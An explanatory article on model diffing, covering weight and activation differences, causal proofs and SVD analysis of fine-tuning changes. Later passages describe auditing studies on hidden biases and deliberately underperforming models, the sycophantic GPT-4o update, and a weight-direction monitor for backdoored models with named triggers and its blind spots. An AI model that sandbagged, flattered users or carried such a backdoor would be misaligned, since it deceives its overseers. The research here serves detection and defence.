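# Comparing two versions of a neural network: from weight differences to the layers responsible

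## Two versions of one network, and three questions about the difference

Model diffing is the comparison of two trained neural networks, usually an older version and a newer one made from it, to find out what changed inside. The name comes from diff, a programming tool that lists the lines that differ between two files. Developers often alter trained networks, for example by replacing the last layer of an image classifier so that it sorts images into new categories, or by training a language model further so that it follows instructions. Afterwards, someone may want to know which stored numbers changed, where the computation first differs from the old version's, and which of the changes produced the behaviour they now see. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can involve different parts of the network.

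### Operators, weights and activations

A neural network is a graph of simple numerical steps called operators, such as a matrix multiplication, a normalisation or the addition of two vectors. Many operators use weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers an operator outputs are its activations, which depend on the input. Each arrow in the graph runs from an operator to one that uses its output. If a path of arrows leads from operator A to operator B, A is upstream of B and B is downstream of A. A layer is a group of operators that designers treat as one unit. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and any other values the network needs to run.

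In an image classifier, a stack of convolutional layers (small filters that slide across the image) reduces the pixels to a list of numbers. A final matrix multiplication turns that list into one raw score per category, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The part that produces the logits is the classifier head, and everything before it is the backbone. The boundary between them is partly a matter of convention. Takhirov's *(beta) Quantized Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* counts the final several layers as the head, while many people count only the last one.

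A transformer language model has the same two parts. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. That vector passes through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the running vector, called the residual stream, and adds the result back in. Because blocks add to the stream rather than overwrite it, block 40 can still use what block 10 contributed. Within a block, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small sub-network called an MLP works on each token separately. After the last block, the head turns the final vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

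### How a new version arises

The old version is the checkpoint somebody started from, and the new version is the one they made from it. The most local change is to replace the head. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows this for BERT, a transformer that developers often adapt to classify text. Loading the model with five labels discards the pretrained head and puts a randomly initialised one in its place. A forum thread, *How do I change the classification head of a model?*, describes a token classifier that goes from 17 labels to 10. The old head has 17 rows of 768 weights and the new one has 10, with one further number per label, so the new head holds 7,690 numbers, none of which come from the old one. The two heads have different shapes, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the backbone has the same shape in both versions, so comparing it makes sense.

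A fresh head gives useless scores until it is trained. In a PyTorch tutorial, Chilamkurthy describes two common ways to adapt a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. One is to train only the final layer and freeze all other weights, so the backbone serves as a fixed feature extractor. The other is full fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained values and may change every weight in the network.

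LoRA falls between these. It leaves a chosen weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction sBA, where B and A are thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. The network then computes with W + sBA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, training adjusts about 65,500 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. The developer can keep the correction in a separate file, which leaves the original weights identical bit for bit, or merge it into W and save the sum.

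Merging a LoRA update into a checkpoint can lose part of the update, because the checkpoint stores each weight to limited precision and rounding can erase small changes. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares trained LoRA updates with the changes that survived in the stored weights of two 120-billion-parameter models, one in a 16-bit format and one in a 4-bit format. The overall change was similar in size in both models, but a group of weights called the shared experts accounted for 43% of it in the 16-bit model and did not change at all in the 4-bit model. The 4-bit model also gained less on benchmarks. So even someone who knows exactly what training did has to inspect the stored weights to learn what the new version contains.

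### Three questions

With old weights and new weights in hand, there are three things to ask:

1. Which stored weights differ?
2. On a given input, at which operator do the activations first differ?
3. Which of the altered weights cause a given change in behaviour?

The two files are enough to show which stored weights differ, without running the network. A comparison script in *BrainSurgery* (2026) matches the blocks of weights by name, lists any that only one file contains, and checks the rest for differences in shape, number format and value. Where the shapes match, subtracting the old weights from the new gives the weight difference, ΔW.

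Running both versions on the same input and subtracting their activations at each operator gives the activation difference, Δh, which shows where the activations diverge. Δh depends on the input, because a changed weight has no effect when it multiplies a zero but may have a large effect on the next image.

Finding the cause of a behaviour takes an experiment. The first step is to define the behaviour, for example as a changed label or the rate at which a model refuses requests. Then one can put the old weights back into part of the new version and see whether the behaviour goes away, or copy part of the new weights into the old version and see whether it appears. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that swapping one part can change the behaviour a great deal even when most of the mechanism behind it is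 elsewhere in the network.

### A case with three different answers

Suppose a toy classifier has three layers, each a two-by-two matrix, and the third is the head, with one score for cat and one for dog. (A real network puts a non-linear step between layers. The usual one replaces negative numbers with zero, and would change nothing here.) Somebody alters one weight in each layer. On the input (1, 0) the two versions compute the following:

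| Layer | Old weights, by row | New weights, by row | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 5) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |
| 3, the head | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | (2, 0) and (3, 0) | cat 2, dog 1 | cat 2, dog 3 |

The weights differ in all three layers. The largest difference by far is in layer 1, where a weight went from 0 to 5, but that weight multiplies the second input number, which is zero, so layer 1's output is unchanged. The activations first differ at layer 2, but only in the second number, which the head (layer 3) multiplies by zero in both versions. The change in layer 3 turns the label from cat to dog. Restoring the old head returns the label to cat, whichever version layers 1 and 2 come from, and putting only the new head into the old version changes the label to dog.

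When the input is changed to (1, 1), the large weight in layer 1 takes effect, and the activations diverge there instead. The label still depends only on the head, but the margin also depends on layer 1. The new version puts dog ahead by 6 points, and restoring the old layer 1 cuts the lead to 1. So the causal answer depends on which behaviour is being explained, even when the weights and the input stay the same.

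Real networks show the same separation, but less clearly. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve competitive programming problems. One model was rewarded for passing only small tests, and it came to write more programs that ran out of time or memory. Another, trained from the same checkpoint, had to pass stricter tests. Neither model was made from the other, but the three questions still apply. In the 64-layer model, each layer would account for 1.56% of the squared weight difference if it were spread evenly. Layers 2 to 63 were all close to that share, while layers 0 and 1 differed markedly less.

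The change in behaviour was much more concentrated. When Zheng and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between the two models, the first sixteen and last sixteen layers made almost no difference to the number of timeouts. Layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, accounted for roughly half of the shift, and layers 16 to 47 for all of it. Layer 0 did change a little, so the two models' activations should begin to differ there on almost any prompt, even though the early layers have almost no influence on the behaviour.

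*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) gives a reason not to use the size of ΔW as a stand-in for importance. In its experiments on Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, some training runs updated only a random subset of weights. The experiments measured how far each model's 25 most likely tokens drifted from the base model's. The random subsets moved by about as much as carefully selected ones, but training them hardly changed the model's predictions.

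Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a related mismatch. In a 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning changed the attention weights of the last layer about twice as much as those of the early layers. But when they confined LoRA to one part of the network at a time, it worked poorly in the top fifth of the layers and well in the middle. On a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA in a single fifth of the layers, away from both ends, reached 37.5% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for LoRA in every layer. These results are limited evidence about which layers produce the effects of an existing fine-tune, since the best layers to train may be different ones. Their more direct test, exchanging blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models, changed the score on a general-knowledge benchmark by only 0.001 to 0.003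 in the case they report in detail, which is too little to settle much.

### Where "model diffing" comes from, and why auditors want it

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, the interpretability group led by Chris Olah, which stated the problem in 2018. In November 2019, Evan Hubinger described the idea in a widely read forum post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a summary of Olah's thinking that Olah called "pretty accurate". The purpose there was to let an overseer follow a model through training, comparing successive versions at the level of concepts to see what the model was turning into.

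The analogy with software review is in the 2024 note, which Olah co-wrote after moving to Anthropic. Engineers review a program update by reading the lines that changed, and auditors might likewise check a model's safety by looking at how it differs from one already in use. Researchers now tend to use the phrase for differences in features (the concepts a network represents) and circuits (the groups of weights that compute them), which is how Barez and colleagues define it. Questions about stored weights and first differences are more elementary, but anyone who wants to explain a new feature will face them.

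Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write safety tests for risks they have already thought of, so the tests can miss others. A programmer reviewing an update to a million lines of code reads the 50 that changed, and a model auditor would like to do something similar. The post's example is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. Comparing it with the previous version might have flagged the problem before release, but this is untested because nobody ran the comparison.

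Auditing without that kind of help is hard. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) describe exercises in which teams searched for 52 biases hidden in a model, and some failed after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified one correctly. When Kocher and colleagues compared only the logits of a bias-injected model and its base on ordinary text, a single pass revealed words related to about a third of the biases. They also argue that the change should be manageable because fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining, so it probably reweights existing behaviour more than it builds anything new.

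There is some support for this. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a crosscoder, a tool that learns a common dictionary of features for both. Of a million features, only four to five thousand were specific to each model. Most of those had no obvious meaning, however, and a list of several thousand is much harder to understand than 50 lines of code.

The software analogy fits a replaced head fairly well, since the two files differ only there, but it fits full fine-tuning badly. In the models that Zheng and colleagues compared, every layer had changed, and the ten strongest directions of change in a layer accounted for only 10 to 19% of its weight difference. Any short list of changes to review in such a case would have to describe features or behaviours rather than individual weights.

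An auditor who compares two versions also assumes that the old one is sound, so the comparison will not reveal faults that both versions share. The auditor cannot skip the layers whose weights stayed the same, because a changed layer earlier in the network can alter their input and therefore their output. Anthropic likens the job to checking a new edition of an encyclopedia, where only the added entries can contain new errors, but the analogy is limited because encyclopedia entries do not feed into one another as layers do.

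## Why a change shows first at the altered operator and not before it

In any network, changing one layer can alter only that layer's output and whatever is computed from it. If somebody replaces the head and leaves the rest alone, the backbone must produce exactly the same activations as before on the same image. If an earlier layer's activations do differ, either something besides the head changed or the two runs weren't comparable.

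### The proof

An operator's parents are the operators whose outputs it uses. If both versions of the network receive the same input and differ only in a set of altered operators, every operator that is neither altered nor downstream of an altered one gives the same output in both.

With the input fixed, an operator that is neither altered nor downstream of an altered one gives the same output in both versions. If the graph has no loops, one can prove this by listing these operators so that each comes after its parents. Any parent of a listed operator is also on the list, since a parent that was altered or downstream of an alteration would put that operator downstream too. The first operator on the list applies an unaltered function to the fixed input, so its output is the same in both versions. Each later operator applies an unaltered function to inputs already shown to agree, so its output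 agrees too.

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) write a network as D(W·U(x)), where U is everything upstream of the weight matrix W and D is everything downstream. In a plain chain of layers, W doesn't occur in U(x), so changing W can't change U(x).

The version for graphs also covers parallel branches. Suppose one backbone feeds two heads, one for an object's category and one for its position in the image. Replacing the category head doesn't change the position scores. Similarly, several attention units in a transformer block read the same residual stream in parallel, so altering one doesn't change the outputs of the others in that block. But their outputs all go into the stream, so nearly everything after an altered block is downstream of it.

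Conversely, if an operator's inputs agree between versions but its output doesn't, that operator was altered. *TTrace* (2025) uses this to find bugs in code that spreads training over many devices, by comparing a run of that code with a reference run on a single device. A fault in the first module makes every later module look wrong too, so the tool overwrites each module's inputs with the same numbers in both runs. The error then can't spread, and the faulty module stands out.

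### What the proof assumes

1. Both versions receive the same input, meaning the same numbers after any resizing of the image or splitting of the text into tokens. A language model that continues from its own output breaks this as soon as the two versions choose different tokens.
2. Every operator is deterministic, so the same numbers in always give the same numbers out. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, breaks this. Rounding on real hardware can break it too.
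3. The graph shows every influence. If two operators share a stored matrix, changing the matrix alters both, even if the developer had only one of them in mind.
4. The graph has no loops.

If an earlier layer differs when only the head was meant to change, one of the first three conditions was probably violated.

Without the fourth assumption, "before" has no clear meaning. Suppose a = 1 + b/2 and b = a. The only solution is a = 2 and b = 2. If the second rule changes to b = a/2, the solution becomes a = 4/3 and b = 2/3, so a has changed even though its rule has not. If the second rule changes to b = 2a instead, there is no solution.

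*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows that a model with loops may have exactly one solution before an intervention and none, or several, afterwards, while a model without loops always keeps exactly one. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that without loops one can generate the variables one after another in causal order, and that feedback removes this order. Work that treats neural networks as causal models therefore tends to assume there are no loops. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, considers only models without loops, whose inputs depend on nothing else. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) would call altering an operator an "interventional", an edit to the mechanism that produces a variable.

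Some networks run the same layers several times. The rule still applies if we treat each pass as a separate set of operators, which removes the loop. But then layer 1 on its second pass is downstream of the last layer on its first pass, so layer numbers no longer give the order of computation. *LoopQuant* (2026) measures the effect in two looped language models after quantization, which changes numbers slightly by storing them with fewer bits. The activation difference spiked around the start of a new pass, where the shared layers received the error from the previous pass.

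### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three layers, each a two-by-two matrix. A ReLU, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, follows each of the first two. On the input (1, 2) it computes the following:

- Layer 1 has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The sums are 1 and 3, and the ReLU leaves them alone, so the output is (1, 3).
- Layer 2 has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The sums are −2 and 3, and the ReLU turns them into (0, 3).
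- The head has rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). The logits are 3 and −3.

If we replace the head with one whose rows are (1, 1) and (3, 1), the logits become 3 and 3, so the first class loses its 6-point lead. Layer 1 still gives (1, 3) and layer 2 still gives (0, 3), as they must under the rule.

Next, keep the new head and also change layer 2's first row from (1, −1) to (2, −1). On the input (1, 2), the first sum in layer 2 goes from −2 to −1. The ReLU turns both into zero, so layer 2 still outputs (0, 3) and the logits stay at (3, 3). Judging by activations on this input alone, one would say that only the head had changed. On the input (2, 0) the second alteration shows:

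| Input (2, 0) | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Layer 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Logits | (2, −2) | (4, 8) |

### Silent changes

So an activation difference at an operator proves that the operator or something upstream of it was altered, but an alteration needn't produce a difference, as the cat-and-dog classifier showed. In the network with ReLUs, the change to layer 2 produces no activation difference when both input numbers are zero or positive and the first is no larger than the second. Someone who tested only such inputs would never find the change, however many they ran.

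For small networks, proof is an alternative to sampling. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) describes a tool that tries to prove that two networks' outputs differ by less than a chosen amount on every input in a region. It tracks the difference from neuron to neuron, and where a ReLU outputs zero in both versions throughout the region, the difference after it is exactly zero. Older tools computed the range of each network separately, without using the fact that both receive the same input. They couldn't even prove that two identical networks agree, which ReluDiff did in under a second. In tests on networks for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413. For a large language model, running many varied inputs is the realistic substitute.

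A weight change can also cancel out without a ReLU. If a layer receives (1, 3) and one of its rows changes by (3, −1), that row's output changes by 1 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 0. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, each row can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the output for a given activation. But a random change is almost never exactly a combination of those directions, so I would not expect exact cancellation by chance.

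In practice, changes that have no effect on an input are more often in parts of the network that the input doesn't use. Changing a word's vector has no effect on text without that word. Some language models send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so changing one expert has no effect on text whose tokens all go to other experts.

A difference can also appear and then vanish further on. Suppose one layer multiplies a single number by 2 and the next multiplies the result by 3, and the new version swaps the two multipliers. The value between the layers differs, but both versions output six times the input. Restoring only the first layer in the new version gives four times the input, which neither version would output. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) uses a similar pair of one-number layers to refute a published guarantee that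 making each layer correct for errors from earlier layers could never make the final output worse. The guarantee fails because an earlier error and a layer's own rounding error may cancel each other, so removing one leaves the other to affect the output.

Partial cancellation is common in trained language models. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) compared the 64-layer model Qwen3-32B with a copy rounded to 4 bits. They separated the difference after each block into the part already present before the block and the part added by the block's own update, and found that the two tend to point in opposite directions. Over the first 48 layers, this opposition cancelled half of the squared error that the updates would otherwise have added. When they removed it in blocks 17 to 48, the relative difference at the end of the network almost tripled. A randomly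 initialised network of the same design had almost no opposition, and its final difference was 5.5 times as large, although rounding had changed its weights by about as much. So the size of Δh can stay modest through many altered layers, and close agreement at the output doesn't show that the earlier layers agree.

### Splitting a difference into its parts

On the input (2, 0), the toy network's logits moved by (2, 10). The head received different activations, and it also had different weights. To separate the two, write h and h′ for the activations that enter an operator in the old and new versions, and f and f′ for the old and new operator. Then

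f′(h′) − f(h) = [f(h′) − f(h)] + [f′(h) − f(h)] + [f′(h′) − f′(h) − f(h′) + f(h)].

The first bracket is the inherited difference, which the old operator produces in response to the new activations. The second is the introduced difference, which the new operator produces on the old activations. The third is the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present. The equation is exact for any operator, linear or not, because everything on the right except f′(h′) and −f(h) cancels. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to trace rounding errors through whole transformer blocks.

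For a matrix W, it simplifies to

W′h′ − Wh = WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh.

In the example, Δh is (2, 0), and ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (1, 2):

| Part | Formula | First logit | Second logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | WΔh | 2 | 4 |
| Introduced by the head | ΔWh | 0 | 4 |
| Interaction | ΔWΔh | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 2 | 10 |

The 2-point interaction arises because the new head gives more weight to layer 2's first number, which on this input is above zero only in the new version.

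If an operator is unaltered, f′ equals f, so the last two brackets are zero and the whole difference is inherited. If nothing upstream has changed the operator's input, Δh is zero and the whole difference is introduced. Both cases agree with the rule from the proof, and the split adds how much of the difference is inherited and how much is introduced. For a replaced head, the split covers only the classes that both heads score.

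Some methods divide the difference into only two parts, so they have to include the interaction in those parts. Paulsen and colleagues multiply the upstream difference by the new weights, which in the example makes the inherited part (2, 6) and leaves (0, 4) for the head. One could just as well use the old weights, which gives (2, 4) and (0, 6). Upstream changes then account for either 6 or 4 of the second logit's 10 points, depending on which weights are used. Reporting the interaction separately avoids this ambiguity.

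Percentages need similar care, because the sizes of the parts don't add up to the size of the whole. In the example, the squared lengths of the three parts are 20, 16 and 4, which add up to 40, but the squared length of their sum, (2, 10), is 104. The other 64 comes from the parts pointing in similar directions. If they pointed in opposite directions, the total could be smaller than any one of them.

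In real models, the relative sizes of the three parts depend on the kind of change. Zhou and colleagues rounded Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to 3 bits and compared the parts' squared sizes. The inherited part was the largest at every depth, the introduced part was noticeable mainly in early layers, and the interaction was small across most of the network. Fine-tuning can produce a large interaction. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) combined the early layers of one version with the late layers of the other, in all four combinations, for five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. On average, the tuned late layers raised the tuned model's preferred token relative to the base model's choice by 0.76 logits when they received the base model's activations, and by 2.44 when they received the tuned model's own. The interaction was therefore 1.68 logits, more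 than twice the late layers' effect without the upstream changes.

### Why gradients can point to the wrong layer

Many tools for explaining a network's output rely on gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit would change if that activation rose slightly. Attribution methods use these gradients to score how much each pixel, word or hidden activation contributed to an output, and often display the scores as a heat map. Looking for the layers where two versions' maps differ can be a misleading way to find the layers responsible for a change.

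If we replace only the toy network's head and use the input (1, 2) again, the gradient of the second logit at layer 2's output changes from (2, −1) to (3, 1), because that gradient is the head's second row. Layer 2's activations are (0, 3) in both versions. A common attribution score multiplies each activation by its gradient, and at layer 2 this score goes from (0, −3) to (0, 3). At the input, it goes from (−1, −2) to (1, 2). Everything that counted against the second class now counts in its favour, at every layer. Someone comparing the two attribution maps might well conclude that the backbone had learned to process the input differently, even though it is identical in both versions.

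The cause is that a gradient at any layer depends on all the weights between that layer and the output. A changed head can't affect earlier activations, but it can affect every earlier gradient. (Training uses gradients to adjust weights, so if the backbone isn't frozen, a new head will soon lead to real changes upstream. Those are further alterations, and they show up in the stored weights.)

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, demonstrated the effect on real image classifiers. They trained different heads on identical frozen backbones, changing only the loss, the formula that scores errors during training. They showed each network a grid of images from different classes and measured what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class. With layer-wise relevance propagation, a widely used method, changing the loss raised the share from 52%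 to 92% for one backbone and from 19% to 51% for another. The results were less consistent for two simpler gradient-based methods on conventional networks, but the effect also appeared with LIME, which uses no gradients and relies on how the output changes when the input is perturbed. So the problem extends to any score that describes the whole route from input to output, since that route includes the head.

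Maps can even differ when the two versions make the same predictions. Adding the same vector to every row of a head shifts all logits equally on any given input, and the conversion to probabilities cancels a shift that all classes share. For example, adding (0, 3) to both rows of the toy network's old head changes the logits on the input (1, 2) from (3, −3) to (12, 6). The lead is still 6 points, so the probabilities stay the same, but layer 2's score for the second class goes from (0, −3) to (0, 6). Gairola and colleagues built a pair of equivalent heads like this for a real network, and the share of attribution on the right image was 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that taking gradients of the probabilities instead of the logits removes this artefact, though it doesn't help when the new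 head makes different predictions.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, object more broadly to explaining two checkpoints separately and comparing the results. They imagine a medical chatbot that recommends urgent care in 90% of emergencies before an update and 20% after it. Attribution maps might show that words such as "mild" had gained influence and "chest pain" had lost it, which would be useful but wouldn't locate the change. In their example the update is only a new prompt, so every layer keeps its old weights. They want such findings backed by interventions that test whether a suspected cause changes the behaviour. Comparing activations directly is enough to show whether a layer's output has changed. For the toy network with the new head, subtracting layer 2's old output from its new one on the input (1, 2) gives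 (0, 0).

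## Comparing the stored weights

Altering an operator can't change anything upstream of it, but to use this rule we need to know which operators were altered. We can mostly find this out by comparing the weights stored in the two checkpoints. The comparison also gives the size of each change and the directions in which it acts. These are useful clues to what the change does, but they can be misleading on their own.

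### Taking an inventory

A checkpoint stores its weights in named arrays called tensors, typically one for each matrix. Before subtracting anything, go through the two sets of files in this order:

1. Match the tensors by name and list any that only one version contains. A renamed tensor appears as one missing and one extra, so also compare the contents of unmatched tensors that have the same shape.
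2. Compare shapes and number formats. If the old version uses 32 bits per weight and the new one 16, round the old weights to 16 bits first. If they then agree, the new version differs only by rounding.
3. Test each matched pair for exact equality. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values differ by about 0.4 to 0.8% of a weight's size, so a tolerance of 1% would hide many real changes.
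4. Include stored numbers that aren't weights, such as the running averages that some normalisation layers keep. A 4-bit file stores each weight as a short code and a scale that many codes share, so two versions with the same codes and different scales have different weights.
5. Compare the configuration and tokenizer files. The tokenizer turns text into token numbers, so if it has changed, the same sentence can reach identical weights as a different input.

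*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* describes a complete check of this kind on its two fine-tuned versions of Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5. Every weight in the trained matrices had to equal the old weight plus the LoRA update, rounded to the storage format. All other tensors, the scales and the configuration files had to match Nvidia's release byte for byte. In the 16-bit version, only 2.6% of the weights in the trained matrices had changed.

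If the developer keeps a LoRA update in a separate file, that file holds the whole change to the weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, compute this change as ΔW = (α/r)BA, where r is the width of the thin matrices B and A, and α is a setting in the configuration. They mostly use r = 8 and α = 16, so leaving out the factor α/r would give half the true change.

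Even when the inventory is correct, the software that runs the model may not use everything in the files. An earlier Nemotron adapter contained updates to 232 matrices, but the serving software ignored the updates to 80 of them without giving an error message.

### When the heads have different classes

Parts of two heads may be comparable even when the whole heads can't be subtracted, as with the token classifier that went from 17 labels to 10. Each row of a head belongs to one class, and the configuration usually lists which. One can match the rows of shared classes by name and subtract them. Matching by position is risky, because row 3 may stand for places in one version and dates in the other. If a language model's vocabulary was enlarged, one can likewise match rows by token rather than position, using the tokenizer to find each token's row.

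Before subtracting, it helps to remove any shift that all the rows have in common, since it doesn't affect the probabilities. In each version, take the average of the shared rows and subtract it from each of them. For example, the heads with rows (1, 1) and (2, −1) and with rows (1, 4) and (2, 2) look quite different, but both become (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). (This doesn't apply if each class gets its own yes-or-no probability.)

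If the new head started from random numbers, subtracting the old one gives very little information, even where the class names match. It is better to record the head as replaced and leave it out of any averages.

### How far each tensor moved

For the tensors that do match in shape, the usual measure is the relative change

ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the toy network with ReLUs, layer 2 went from rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) to rows (2, −1) and (0, 1). One entry changed by 1, and the old matrix has norm √3, so ρ is about 0.58. Dividing by ‖W‖ makes large and small tensors comparable, but it fails for a tensor that started at or near zero, so the undivided norm belongs in the report as well.

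Full fine-tuning can change some depths much more than others. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a 109-million-parameter transformer that had learned to predict orbits, training it to predict the gravitational force at each point. The relative change in the weights was under 0.02 in blocks 0 to 4 and over 0.10 in blocks 5 to 10, particularly in the MLPs and in the matrices that produce attention's output. They also compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. The early blocks stayed close to 1, while the heavily altered ones fell below 0.2. They conclude that the weight changes caused the drop. That is plausible, but differences in earlier blocks also affect the activations of later ones, so finding both changes at the same depths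 doesn't prove it.

There is no general threshold below which ρ is negligible. For the 16-bit Nemotron update, ρ over the trained matrices was 0.000031, hundreds of times smaller than 0.02. Yet the model's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, rose from 63.3% to 69.1% when the same team tested both versions.

Squared norms add up across tensors, so one can also calculate each part's share of the total change. In the 16-bit Nemotron model, the input matrices of the Mamba layers held 52% of the change. (Mamba layers carry information along the text in a running state, whereas attention looks back at earlier tokens.) The shared experts, sub-networks that process every token, held 43%, and attention held 6%. More than half of the change was in the last third of the network.

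Storage format can greatly change these shares. When the developers merged the same LoRA update into Nvidia's 4-bit release, the shared experts lost all of it. The attention and Mamba matrices, which that release stores in 8 bits, kept only 12% and 8% of the norm of their updates, respectively. For their own 4-bit version, the developers therefore froze the shared experts and trained some neighbouring matrices that Nvidia stores in 16 bits. In that version, the Mamba input matrices held 78% of the change, the attention matrices 12% and the neighbouring matrices 10%.

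Rounding does this because a stored weight changes only if its update reaches halfway to the next available value. In the 16-bit model, the median update was 1.5% of the gap between values, so most weights rounded back to where they started. The few that changed moved by a whole step, which is how 2.6% of the weights could retain 34% of the update's norm. The stored change also pointed in a different direction from the trained update, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The difference between two files is exactly the change in the weights that the new version runs on, but it can be a poor guide to the update that training produced.

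### The main directions of a weight difference

A single norm hides whether a change responds to one pattern in the input or to thousands. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, separates them:

1. Find the input direction v₁, a vector of length 1, that ΔW turns into the longest output.
2. Call the length of that output σ₁, the first singular value, and its direction u₁.
3. Subtract the matrix σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ from ΔW, and repeat with the remainder until nothing is left.

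The result is ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest singular value first. The v directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. If the layer receives an activation a, the change adds

ΔWa = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

to its output. Each v is an input pattern, v·a measures how strongly the activation contains that pattern, σ is the amplification, and u is what the layer adds in response.

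Suppose ΔW has rows (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6). Then v₁ is (0.6, 0.8), σ₁ is 10 and u₁ is (1, 0), while v₂ is (0.8, −0.6), σ₂ is 1 and u₂ is (0, 1). Two inputs of equal length get very different responses:

| Input a | v₁·a | v₂·a | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | (50, 0) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | (0, 5) |

The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, here 100 + 1 = 101. Dividing this sum by the largest squared singular value gives the stable rank, here 1.01, which is a rough count of how many directions matter. A LoRA update of width 8 has at most eight directions before rounding, while full fine-tuning has no such limit.

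The leading directions plausibly reflect what the training data had in common. One step of plain gradient descent on one example changes a matrix by −ηgaᵀ, where a is the activation the matrix received, g is the gradient at its output and η is the step size. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) considers training that repeats one example while a stays fixed. Every step then has the same aᵀ, so the total change has a single direction, with v₁ along a, however many steps there are. With many examples, recurring patterns can accumulate while others partly cancel, but each behaviour does not necessarily get its own direction.

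### Finding behaviours in the leading directions

Zhong and Raghunathan used the directions to monitor a model while it runs. For the two matrices in each block that write into the residual stream (the last in attention and the last in the MLP), they kept the top 20 u directions of ΔW. They then recorded how closely the residual stream aligned with each direction during ordinary conversations, and flagged any input whose alignment fell outside the recorded range. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n. For 1,280 directions and 50,000 inputs that is about 5%, and they measured rates below 1%.

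The main test was on backdoored models, which drop their safety training when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The monitor caught at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of nine set-ups, and 67% in the ninth. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the ninth figure was lower because the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained that model with rarer triggers, the monitor caught 53% from the prompt alone, up from 27%, but the overall figure rose only from 67% to 70%, so common triggers may not be the whole explanation. On three models trained to forget a topic, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about that topic.

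They also looked for undocumented effects of fine-tuning in three widely used models. Another model summarised the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The directions matched the training data less closely. About 5 to 8% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples involved mathematics, but only 1.5% of its directions did, perhaps because the training had little effect on its mathematical ability. This kind of search also depends on the conversations available, since it can't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

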